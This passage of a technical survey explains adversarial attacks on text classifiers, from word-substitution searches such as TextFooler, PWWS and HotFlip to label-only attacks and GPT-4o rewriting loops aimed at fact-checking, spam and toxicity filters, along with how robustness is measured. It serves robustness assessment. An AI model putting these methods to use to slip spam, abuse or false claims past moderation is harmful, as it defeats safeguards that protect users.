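queries. Here that makes $1 + 20 + 4 \times 50 = 221$. The filters run on the attacker's computer, so every candidate they reject saves a query. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, with 16.7% of the words changed, or between three and four per review. For reviews averaging 215 words, the formula predicts about 870 queries for the 13 or so words that the attack changed, but the reported average is 1,134. The attack probably spent the rest on words for which no candidate helped and on reviews where it failed.

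TextFooler ranks the words only once. In the example, deleting "dragged" from the original review lowered the score by 0.06, but replacing it at the end of the attack lowered the score by 0.14, because the review had few other negative words left. Repeating the ranking after every replacement would detect such changes in a word's importance, but it would take up to 20 more queries each time.

Ranking the words is well worth the extra queries. Jin and colleagues compared it with choosing words at random, while changing the same share of each text. On the short film reviews, BERT correctly classified 86.0% of all test texts without an attack, 68.3% when the attack chose words at random, and 11.5% when it used the ranking.

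The sentence filter makes the attack harder. Without it, TextFooler reduced accuracy on the longer reviews to 11.2% instead of 13.6%, and needed 884 queries instead of 1,134. The filter differs between the paper's main text and its pseudocode. In the main text, it compares each new version with the original. In the pseudocode, it compares each new version with the most recent changed version, which would let the meaning drift a little at every step. Anyone relying on a TextFooler result should check which comparison their software makes.

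### Other ways to search

An attacker can rank words without deleting them. To measure a word's influence, DeepWordBug can replace it with an unknown word, and BERT-Attack hides it from the model. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses LIME, a tool that estimates each word's influence by testing many altered versions of a text. DeepWordBug can also compare the score for the part of a text from one word to the end with the score for the same passage without that word. This worked best against an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order. Averaged over eight datasets, it cut the LSTM's accuracy by 68% of its original value, compared with 7% for words chosen at random.

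TextBugger saves queries on long texts by ranking sentences before words. It sends each sentence to the model separately, ignores those that don't get the same label as the whole text, and starts with the sentence that scores highest for that label. For ten sentences of 20 words each, deleting every word in turn would take 200 queries. Ranking the sentences takes 10, and ranking the words in the top sentence takes another 20. The saving shrinks if the attacker has to change words in more sentences.

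TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE all use greedy search, which keeps the best replacement at each step and never undoes it. PWWS is also greedy, but it tests the synonyms before deciding the order in which to replace words. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines a word's saliency as the fall in the correct label's probability when an unknown word replaces it. According to *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), PWWS multiplies this saliency by the fall in probability that the word's best synonym causes.

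This avoids wasting changes on important words that have no useful synonyms. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.15 but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.02, while another has a saliency of 0.09 and a synonym that lowers it by 0.10. The products are 0.003 and 0.009, so PWWS changes the less salient word first, while TextFooler would start with the more salient one. But PWWS has to test synonyms for every word. For a 20-word text with five synonyms per word, that takes 1 + 20 + 100 = 121 queries before the attacker combines any changes, or 1,021 with 50 synonyms per word.

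*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which improves many versions of a text in parallel. It starts with 60 versions, each with one word replaced. For each replacement, the algorithm picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds its eight nearest neighbours. The attacker uses a separate language model to select the four that best fit the context, queries the target with each, and keeps the one for which the target gives the desired wrong label the highest score.

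The best version passes unchanged into the next generation. The other 59 versions are "children", each made from two parent versions chosen at random with a preference for high scores. A child takes the word at each position from one parent or the other, then has one more word replaced. The process stops when the model gives a version the wrong label, or after 20 generations.

A genetic algorithm can recover from a bad choice. If "dreary" combines poorly with later changes, TextFooler can't undo that choice, but a version of the review without "dreary" may survive in the genetic algorithm's population. However, the genetic algorithm needs many more queries. With four queries per replacement, the first generation takes 240, more than the whole TextFooler attack on the 20-word review, and each later generation takes at least 236.

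The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of the film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version succeeded on only 52%. But the greedy version chose at random which words to change, so this result does not show that genetic search beats TextFooler or PWWS, which rank words by importance.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) ran PWWS and the genetic attack on the same four undefended models. PWWS lowered accuracy more on three of them. One of the three, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, was 9.0% accurate under PWWS and 30.2% accurate under the genetic attack. The word substitutions available to each attack may explain part of the difference. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) notes that the genetic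 attack's language model removes 65% of candidate words on average, a restriction that PWWS doesn't have.

These attacks start from scratch on each text, but a real attacker can learn from earlier attempts. In *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, Li and Yang (2022) trained a simple model on past queries to predict which words are worth changing. They also identified the replacement that had lowered the score most, then tried synonyms that differ from the original word in a similar way. On long film reviews, their method cut TextFooler's average from 1,134 queries to 404 and left the target model's accuracy under attack almost the same. Li and Yang report a 3- to 30-fold reduction in queries, but their table shows only a 1.8- to 2.8-fold reduction for TextFooler. The larger reductions are for the genetic attack, which they also ran with a much smaller population.

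Li and Yang estimate that 1,000 queries to Google's language API cost $0.50 to $1, which is little if the result is a template for thousands of spam messages. An assessor who attacks each text separately may therefore overestimate what a persistent attacker would pay per success.

### What HotFlip gains from gradients

HotFlip shows how much of this searching an attacker with white-box access can skip. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the character's place in the alphabet. The model's loss $J$ is a number that rises as the score of the correct label falls. The gradient contains an entry for every character that could stand at position $i$, whether or not it does. HotFlip estimates the effect of changing character $a$ to $b$ as

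$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the entry for the current letter is −0.1 and the entry for "P" is 0.8, changing the letter to "P" should raise the loss by about 0.9. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto switched the predicted label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence).

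One forward pass through the model and one backward pass to compute the gradient are enough to estimate the effect of every possible change. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, an attacker who sees only scores would need nearly 14,000 queries to test the same changes. To combine several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. With 10 partial solutions and five steps, it needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while testing every change at every step would take around 700,000 queries.

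The estimates are only approximate, because replacing a character is not a tiny change. Attacks that used them still fooled a news classifier on 98% of texts. Word replacement was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the original, one or two replacements fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the texts it had classified correctly.

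White-box access saves queries but does not guarantee a stronger attack. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on an LSTM that classified film reviews with 77.3% accuracy. The word-level version of HotFlip, a white-box attack, reduced its accuracy to 64.6%, while TextFooler, which uses only the model's scores, reduced it to 2.2%. The two attacks have different constraints, which probably affected these results more than the level of access did.

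### Results from 2018 to 2026

Li, Ma and colleagues compared three attacks on versions of BERT trained for different tasks. The table shows averages for film reviews, short news items and a dataset of real and fake news articles.

| Texts and original accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 215 words, 90.9% | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
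| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| News topics, 43 words, 94.2% | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | Genetic | 51.0% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| Fake news, 885 words, 97.8% | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
| | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | Genetic | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |

The genetic attack's results for film reviews and fake news come from only 50 texts each, so their margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The difference in the number of queries is still too large to be explained by sampling error.

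Accuracy under attack also combines errors that help an attacker with errors that don't. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make BERT label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. Someone spreading fake news needs the harder change, and the overall figure makes that look easier than it is. Similarly, DeepWordBug cut an LSTM spam filter's accuracy on Enron emails from 96.4% to 25.8% by changing at most 30 characters in emails averaging 190 words. Some of those errors may be legitimate emails that the filter now blocks, which doesn't help a spammer.

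BAE's results show that context-aware replacements don't always make an attack stronger. Replacements alone were less effective against BERT than TextFooler on six of seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT do little to disturb a classifier built from BERT. Adding insertions made the attack much stronger. On film reviews that BERT originally classified with 85% accuracy, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 32%, BAE's replacements reduced it to 46%, and replacements combined with insertions reduced it to 16%. TextFooler's 32% is more than double the 13.6% in the table, although both tests used BERT and reviews from the same collection. Results from different papers are hard to compare unless the models, test texts and similarity thresholds match.

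TextBugger also worked against commercial services. Li, Ji and colleagues used it on long film reviews to attack sentiment analysis products from ten providers. The attack succeeded on every review that Amazon's and Microsoft's services had classified correctly, and on 70.1% of those that Google's had. For these three services, it changed an average of 1.2% to 5.7% of the words. The companies replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions.

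Researchers still develop new attacks of this kind. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, a genetic algorithm that looks for replacements using the four words on either side of a gap. They compared it with BAE and with A2T, an attack that ranks words by their gradients. These are the results against BERT:

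| Texts and original accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, 84.2% | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| News topics, 95.1% | GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |
| | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| | A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |

GAversary lowers accuracy most, but it also changes the most words and has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity filter. Some of its edits are ungrammatical, such as "over per screen" for "over the screen". A2T uses 18 queries, fewer than one per word, because it can rank words without deleting each one. That makes it a white-box attack, although Singh and colleagues present it as a black-box competitor.

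The GAversary paper's query counts are hard to interpret. The text gives a population of 60, but the settings table gives 20. Even with 20 versions and five edits each, the first generation involves 100 edits, each chosen by its effect on the model's score. Yet the reported average against one of the smaller networks is only 92 queries for the whole attack. GAversary runs on TextAttack, which stores and reuses the model's answers, and this may explain part of the difference.

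The study also leaves out TextFooler, which reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics to 12.5% in 2019 but changed 22% of the words. GAversary's 73.2% is therefore weak evidence that BERT has become harder to fool, or that evolutionary search is now the strongest option. An assessor would learn more by running both attacks on the same model with the same filters.

GAversary attacked BERT and two smaller networks, all much older than the language models that operators now use as classifiers. *LBA* and *PivotAttack* tested large language models, but used only labels. Score-based attacks can also work on these models if the API returns the probability of each possible next word, because the attacker can use the probability of "spam" as a score. If the model writes out its reasoning before it gives the label, that probability can vary from run to run, so a fall of 0.02 after deleting a word may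 be noise. The attacker can average several runs, but running each text four times would raise the maximum for the attack on the 20-word review from 221 queries to 884.

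## Finding an adversarial text from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words the way TextFooler does. In the film review example, TextFooler's first 171 queries would all have returned "negative", so "dull" would have looked no more important than "two", and "dreary" would have looked like no better a replacement than "drab".

The attacker could still try synonyms until one changes the label by itself. Saxena tested an attack that accepted a synonym only if it made the model misclassify the text. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 90.4% to 75%. Accuracy fell to 42.4% when the attack could also identify synonyms that helped but weren't enough on their own.

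### Testing synonyms on part of the text

Saxena's attack, TextDecepter, recognises these synonyms by querying fragments. It first sends the model each sentence separately. The model may label some sentences positive even in a negative review. The attack joins the positive sentences, then adds negative ones, one at a time and later in groups, until the label turns negative. The resulting fragment is often only just negative, so a synonym that is too weak to flip the label of the whole review may flip the fragment's. Lowd and Meek tested words on borderline emails for the same reason.

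TextDecepter orders the words by part of speech, with adjectives before adverbs. Once the model misclassifies the review, the attack restores every original word it can while keeping the review misclassified.

The method assumes that each sentence pushes the decision one way or the other and that these pushes add up. It can also require many queries, because ten negative sentences can form 1,023 different groups. In Saxena's tests on three models, it averaged 107 to 190 queries for short film reviews and 1,230 to 1,918 for long ones.

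### Starting from a wrong decision

Most label-only attacks start at the other end, with a heavily changed text that the model already misclassifies. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, introduced this approach for text. Their attack looks for

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

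The attacker can compute the similarity $\mathrm{Sim}$ on their own computer, and it changes a little with every edit, so it can guide the search in place of the hidden score. The attacker queries the target model only to check whether the label is still wrong.

The attack has three stages:

1. **Random start.** The attack picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there one by one, each with a random synonym of the same part of speech from its 50 nearest neighbours. It stops when the label changes. If the label never changes, the attack fails.
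2. **Restoring words.** It puts back each original word separately and notes which ones leave the label wrong. It then restores those words together, starting with the one that gives the most similar text, until another restoration would make the label correct again.
3. **Searching for closer words.** A genetic algorithm improves the remaining replacements. At a chosen position, it tries the original word again and then every synonym, and keeps the most similar text that still has the wrong label. It also mixes words from two versions of the text, and discards any mixture that the model classifies correctly.

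Here is how the attack might treat the 20-word film review from the TextFooler example, again with invented answers from the model:

| Stage | Replacements in the text | Label | Most queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the original | none | negative | 1 |
| Replace six random words | wooden → stiff, dull → blunt, dragged → hauled, left → departed, boring → tedious, end → finale | positive | 7 |
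| Restore what it can | wooden → stiff, dull → blunt, dragged → hauled, boring → tedious | positive | 15 |
| Try every synonym at the four positions | "blunt" becomes "dreary" in one version, "hauled" becomes "plodded" in another | positive | 219 |

If the algorithm then mixes the two improved versions in the right way, it produces the same text as TextFooler without seeing a score. The search uses most of the queries. The attack may try new words up to 25 times at each position, which could take another few thousand queries for four positions.

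On long film reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words in the average text. Restoring original words reduced that to 6.0%, and the genetic search then reduced it to 3.1%.

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their label-only attack outperformed TextFooler, even though TextFooler uses the model's scores. On short film reviews, their attack cut BERT's accuracy to 7.4% by changing 10.7% of the words, while TextFooler cut it to 11.5% by changing 16.7%. One likely reason is that TextFooler stops at its first success, while the label-only attack keeps improving the text. Another is that the label-only attack has no minimum similarity to the original text. Its average similarity on these reviews was 0.67, whereas BAE rejects anything below 0.8.

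Some of the attack's successes are doubtful. In one, BERT was judging whether a statement about travelling to larger ski resorts followed from another sentence about them. The attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the statement, and BERT switched from "follows" to "neutral", but "neutral" is arguably the correct label for the changed statement. Human evaluators gave the original label to 92% of a sample of these sentence pairs and to 96% of long film reviews.

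### Comparing query counts

Later attacks try to search with fewer queries. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack treat word replacements as movements in the space of word vectors and estimate which direction would improve the text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *HQA-Attack* that these estimates are often inaccurate and waste queries. After restoring each original word, their attack reassesses which word to restore next, because each restoration changes how similar the text is to the original. In the search stage, it queries five random synonyms instead of 50, keeps the best, and uses similarity alone to choose the direction to move from there.

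The table shows results against BERT. TextDecepter's ranges cover two versions with different grammar filters.

| Texts | Attack | Queries per text | Accuracy under attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | TextDecepter | 159–190 on average | 42–46% | 15–16% |
| | TextHoaxer | limit of 1,000 | 1.0% | 11.9% |
| | LeapAttack | limit of 1,000 | 1.0% | 14.6% |
| | HQA-Attack | limit of 1,000 | 1.0% | 11.1% |
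| Long film reviews | TextDecepter | 1,507–1,720 on average | 31–33% | 2% |
| | TextHoaxer | limit of 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| | LeapAttack | limit of 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| | HQA-Attack | limit of 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.6% |

The query figures measure different things. TextDecepter stops soon after it succeeds, so its average is the number of queries it used. The other three can keep improving a successful text until they reach the limit, which the testers set at 1,000. Liu and colleagues also ran these three with 350 queries per review against sentiment services from Google and Alibaba. On Google's service, TextHoaxer changed 7.2% of the words, LeapAttack 10.7% and HQA-Attack 7.1%. *TextHacker* (2022) tested an attack of the same name, which also learns from earlier queries which words matter. At 500 queries, its success rate was 4.3 to 9.3 percentage points higher than TextHoaxer's.

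TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack have identical accuracy under attack because Liu and colleagues gave them the same random start, and that start alone determines whether an attack succeeds. Against a smaller network, it changed 39% of the words in short reviews and left the texts with an average similarity of 0.18 to the originals. An assessor could report a success rate of nearly 100% with texts that barely resemble the originals. For these attacks, the number of texts that succeed with a similarity above a fixed minimum is a more useful figure.

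Even the polished texts don't always keep their meaning. When ten volunteers labelled 50 short reviews from each attack, their answers matched the original label 87.4% of the time for HQA-Attack, 84.8% for TextHoaxer and 84.0% for LeapAttack. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement over labels, but Liu and colleagues give no figure for unchanged reviews, so we can't tell how many.

A bad random start can also limit everything that follows. *LimeAttack* (2023) makes this objection and works from the original text instead. *LBA* keeps the random start but uses the labels to rebuild a ranking of the words. It counts how often each position $j$ was among the changes when the model gave a wrong label, and converts this count $f(j)$ into an importance:

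$$A_j = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

LBA combines this importance with similarity and fluency to decide whether to query a candidate. The formula makes a position with three more counts than another about 20 times as important. An unimportant word can also gain counts if it happens to change alongside an important one, though further sampling may correct the ranking.

### Rewriting whole claims

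A language model can rewrite the entire sentence instead of replacing words in it. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four claim-checking pipelines. The attacker knew whether each claim was true, received only a true-or-false verdict from the pipeline, and could send up to ten queries per claim.

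One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim. Automatic checks then test whether the rewrite is fluent and keeps the original meaning, and the pipeline gives its verdict. If the rewrite fails a check or the verdict is still correct, another copy of GPT-4o reads the results of all previous attempts and revises the instructions for the next rewrite.

The test used 500 political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Perplexity, ICL and Verifact use modern language models and web search, while ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words. In the table, the baseline is the best of four older attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug.

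| Pipeline | Original accuracy | Best baseline | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 58.28% |

The last four columns are attack success rates. Perplexity classified 431 of the 500 claims correctly before the attack, so the 19.95% success rate against it is 86 claims. The attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 per claim in model fees, or roughly $1.50 to $2.50 for each success against Perplexity.

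ClaimBuster's 97.02% needs to be interpreted separately because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. ClaimBuster often gave that answer when a rewrite no longer matched the words in its database. In those cases, someone spreading a false claim avoids a "false" verdict but doesn't get a "true" one.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the baselines is uneven. The older attacks need scores, which the pipelines don't return, so they ran against a surrogate, a version of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned on similar claims. Texts from the older attacks had to fool the surrogate and then transfer to a different system, while the rewriting attack could adjust to the real target.

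The ten-query limit may have weakened the baselines further. The claims average 103 characters, or perhaps 17 words, so TextFooler would need about 18 queries just to rank the words. If the limit also applied to the surrogate, TextFooler ran out of queries before it could replace anything.

Bethany and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from rewriting, because the version with fixed instructions also beat the baselines easily. But that version also queried the target directly, so its results don't separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of access. A label-only word attack run directly on the pipelines would have been a fairer comparison. Such an attack would still struggle with only ten queries, since the one on the film review needed 15 before it began searching for closer words.

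Compared with the fixed-instruction version, the revisions raised success by 10.24 percentage points against ICL, 5.40 against Perplexity, 4.42 against Verifact and 2.00 against ClaimBuster. The gain against Perplexity, the most robust target, was about half the gain against ICL, although Bethany and colleagues describe the gain as largest against the most robust targets. These figures come from a single run, and the rewriting model's output varies between runs.

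It is also uncertain how many of the successful rewrites kept the correct answer. They were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read, and they often contained words such as "might", "some" and "reportedly", which can change whether a claim is true. For example, "The city closed the hospital" may be false while "the city reportedly closed some of the hospital" is true. People helped set the thresholds for two of the automatic checks, using 200 other pairs of claims, but nobody reviewed the successful rewrites. GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and judged whether their meaning had changed.

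The defence uses GPT-4o to put each claim into plain language before the pipeline checks it. This cut the attack's success rate against ICL by 65.18%, from 30.35% to 10.57%, and against the other pipelines by between 40% and 49%. Bethany and colleagues don't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims, or what happens when an attacker adapts to it. An assessor should rerun the loop with the defence in place, because an attacker could look for rewrites that still work after simplification.

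### Rewriting spam and abuse

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified texts from written instructions without task-specific training. One model generates possible reasons for the target's label, another turns them into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original. The attack uses up to eight rounds of feedback.

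Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 47% and 52% of the messages in two spam datasets, 65% of false political claims, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful or offensive posts. PromptAttack, an older method that prompts a language model to introduce typos, synonyms or paraphrases without adapting to the target's outputs, never had a success rate above 1.2% against either model.

The highest figures are the least convincing because Sultana and colleagues found, when they read the rewrites, that hateful and toxic texts had often become less aggressive. All the successful rewrites of hateful posts also passed a separate classifier. They see this as evidence of transfer, but the rewrites would also pass if they had become harmless.

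Spam rewrites often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. A spammer would have to put the real details back, which might change the label again, so an assessor should restore them and query the finished message before counting it as a success. A simpler version of the attack, without separate models for the explanation and instructions, had a higher success rate on spam against Llama-3-70B. However, many of its texts were short fragments of the original message that Llama had scored as similar to it.

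### Small edits against a current decision model

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve kinds of attack on Jev, a model that answers questions by choosing from fixed options or giving a probability instead of writing text. Most of the attacks used Jev's probabilities to guide the search, so this was not a label-only test. An attacker who saw only labels would probably have done worse with the same number of queries.

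The search could not check whether an edit had changed the correct answer. Language models reviewed the texts afterwards and removed those whose correct answer had changed. The table gives the success rates before and after this review.

| Edit | Success before review | Success after review | Query limit | Median queries per successful search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 27.5% | 9.1% | 256 | 109 |
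| Paraphrase of one passage | 10.4% | 8.0% | 64 | 18 |
| Character changes | 41.2% | 24.1% | 1,024 | 578 |
| Flawed argument | 79.6% | 77.2% | 96 | 24 |

A flawed argument is added text that argues for a wrong answer without telling the model to choose it. In one example, a customer asked how many virtual cards they could make per day. Jev had to identify what a direct answer should provide, and correctly chose "limit". After the attacker added an argument that the number of cards depends on the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with at least 96% confidence. Synonyms, misspellings and paraphrases had not changed Jev's answer.

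Before the review, synonyms appeared to succeed three times as often as they really did. The corrected figure of 9.1% also has weaknesses. A better search might exceed it, because this one did not look for a valid replacement when the review removed a text. The reviewers agreed only moderately with labels from another language model. Of the 862 reference answers, 586 are ones that Jev itself gave consistently in ten runs, so the test may over-represent decisions that are hard to change.

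Paraphrasing worked no better than synonyms here, although rewriting was very effective against the claim checkers. Both the targets and the edits differed. The paraphrases in Hu and colleagues' test rearranged a single passage, while the rewritten claims also became longer and more hedged. The large effects in all three studies came with changes to what the text conveys, such as added doubt, a softer tone or a new argument. Similarity scores are also weakest as evidence that the correct answer stayed the same after changes of this kind.

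### Testing a current system with tools from 2020

An assessor can connect TextFooler to a service that returns only labels by treating each label as a score of 1 or 0. The software will run, but it will give most words an importance of zero and reject every synonym that doesn't change the label by itself. The report may then show high accuracy under attack only because the search had no graded scores to guide it. Running TextFooler on a surrogate model avoids this problem, but if the attack fails, that may only mean that the texts did not transfer from the surrogate to the service.

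If users see only labels, the assessor should include a label-only word attack that queries the service directly. The attack should require a minimum similarity to the original text and have enough queries to improve on its random starting point. The test should also include a rewriting loop, and added arguments if an attacker could insert them. A person should read the successful texts, because the automatic checks in these studies accepted softened insults and shortened spam.

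Older kinds of edit are still worth testing. Character changes turned almost a quarter of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones, and *LBA* tests its synonym attack on GPT-4o, among other models. Hu and colleagues used their own synonym search, so they have not shown that TextFooler fails on Jev. Even a success rate of 9.1% could be enough for a spammer, who needs only one working version of a message and can start from a dozen drafts.

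## Measuring robustness to adversarial text

Reviewing the texts from the synonym attack on Jev cut the attack's measured success rate by two thirds. Gaps this large are common, because the reported rate depends on which texts the tester counts as well as on how well the attack works.

### One attack, several figures

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack alters 540 of those 900 so that the model misclassifies them. Human raters then read the 540 altered texts and reject half of them because the meaning has changed so much that the original label no longer applies.

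| Flips that count | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 540 | 540 / 900 = 60% | 360 / 1,000 = 36% |
| The 270 that raters accept | 270 / 900 = 30% | 630 / 1,000 = 63% |

In each row, the two figures are linked by the model's accuracy without an attack, or clean accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

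Other ways of counting produce different figures. Dividing all the flips by all 1,000 texts gives 54%, and dropping the rejected texts from the test gives 270 / 630, or 43%. A report should therefore include the counts as well as the percentages.

The second row counts each rejected text as a failed attack. A better search might have found an acceptable version of the same text, so 30% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve on these texts.

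A useless model can also have a low attack success rate. A filter that labels every message as spam has an attack success rate of zero, because no edit changes its output. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares defences by clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate and the average number of queries. It also limits the attacker's changes, for example to at most 30% of the words in a short news item and 10% in a long film review.

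### What human raters found

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed people original texts next to versions altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the paper proposes. The paper also warns against asking only how similar two texts are, since raters may call them similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

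They then built a stricter TextFooler. It requires a word similarity of at least 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the version they started from, and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. It also rejects any text in which a grammar checker finds new errors. The average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. The word similarity limit caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate rose again to 52.9–87.1%.

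Looser rules also explain why Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the genetic attack had achieved. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same rules, the genetic search succeeded more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under TextFooler's rules and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones. Changing the search moved the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, compared with about 80 for changing the rules.

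Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher verdict. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful texts from four substitution attacks did not preserve meaning. However, nobody judged those texts as wholes. Hauser and colleagues took 100 word substitutions from each attack, showed each one in a short fragment of its text, and asked five crowd workers whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A substitution was valid if its average rating reached "somewhat agree", and a text was valid only if all its substitutions were. If $q$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ is the share of texts with $i$ substitutions, their estimate is

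$$P(\text{valid text}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ was 0.24. By this formula, a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance.

The formula assumes that the substitutions within a text are valid or invalid independently. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of valid texts too high, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes add up. But valid substitutions may also cluster in the same texts, which could make the estimate too low. If a quarter of the texts had only valid substitutions and the rest had only invalid ones, a quarter of the texts would be valid, however many words the attack had changed.

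Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge whole film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some unchanged and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants labelled each review positive or negative without seeing the original, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table compares the two studies on the four attacks that both covered.

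| Attack | Substitutions that keep the meaning (Hauser) | Estimated texts that keep the meaning (Hauser) | Texts given the original label (Dyrmishi) | Texts that looked altered (Dyrmishi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| None (unchanged texts) | – | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

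Both studies rank the attacks in the same order on validity, but they give very different impressions of TextFooler. Most of its substitutions alter the meaning somewhat, yet readers label its texts almost as accurately as unchanged ones. A negative review can remain clearly negative after an inexact substitution. If the model only has to tell positive from negative, mislabeling such a review is still an error, so Hauser and colleagues' 96% does not mean that 96% of the model's errors were false alarms. For BAE, however, readers' accuracy of 55.4% is close to guessing between two labels, so many of its texts no longer have a clear correct answer.

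Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40%, so their figures do not describe the typical output of each attack. Their participants also knew that some texts had been altered, so ordinary readers would probably be less suspicious.

These participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the unchanged texts. In the worked example, raters with that error rate would reject about 60 of the 540 flipped texts even if every one still deserved its original label. An assessor should therefore mix unchanged texts into the sample, without telling the raters which they are, and report separate rejection rates for the flipped and unchanged texts.

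### When a clumsy text is good enough

An attacker needs a text that serves the attack's purpose, and it may not have to read naturally or keep exactly the original meaning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions how relevant and realistic small changes are as a model of security threats. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as the meaning is the same.

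A spam advertisement rewritten to change the price or praise the product in different words has a different meaning, but it is still spam and can still sell the product. Evaluators should therefore ask raters whether they would call the message spam and whether the offer and the link still work. Similarly, a misspelled insult is still effective if its target can read it.

A changed prediction does not show that the model made an error if the edit also changed the correct answer. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler replaced "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" in a positive review. The model's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would agree with the new label. Likewise, if rewriting a false claim makes it true, a claim checker that accepts it does not spread misinformation.

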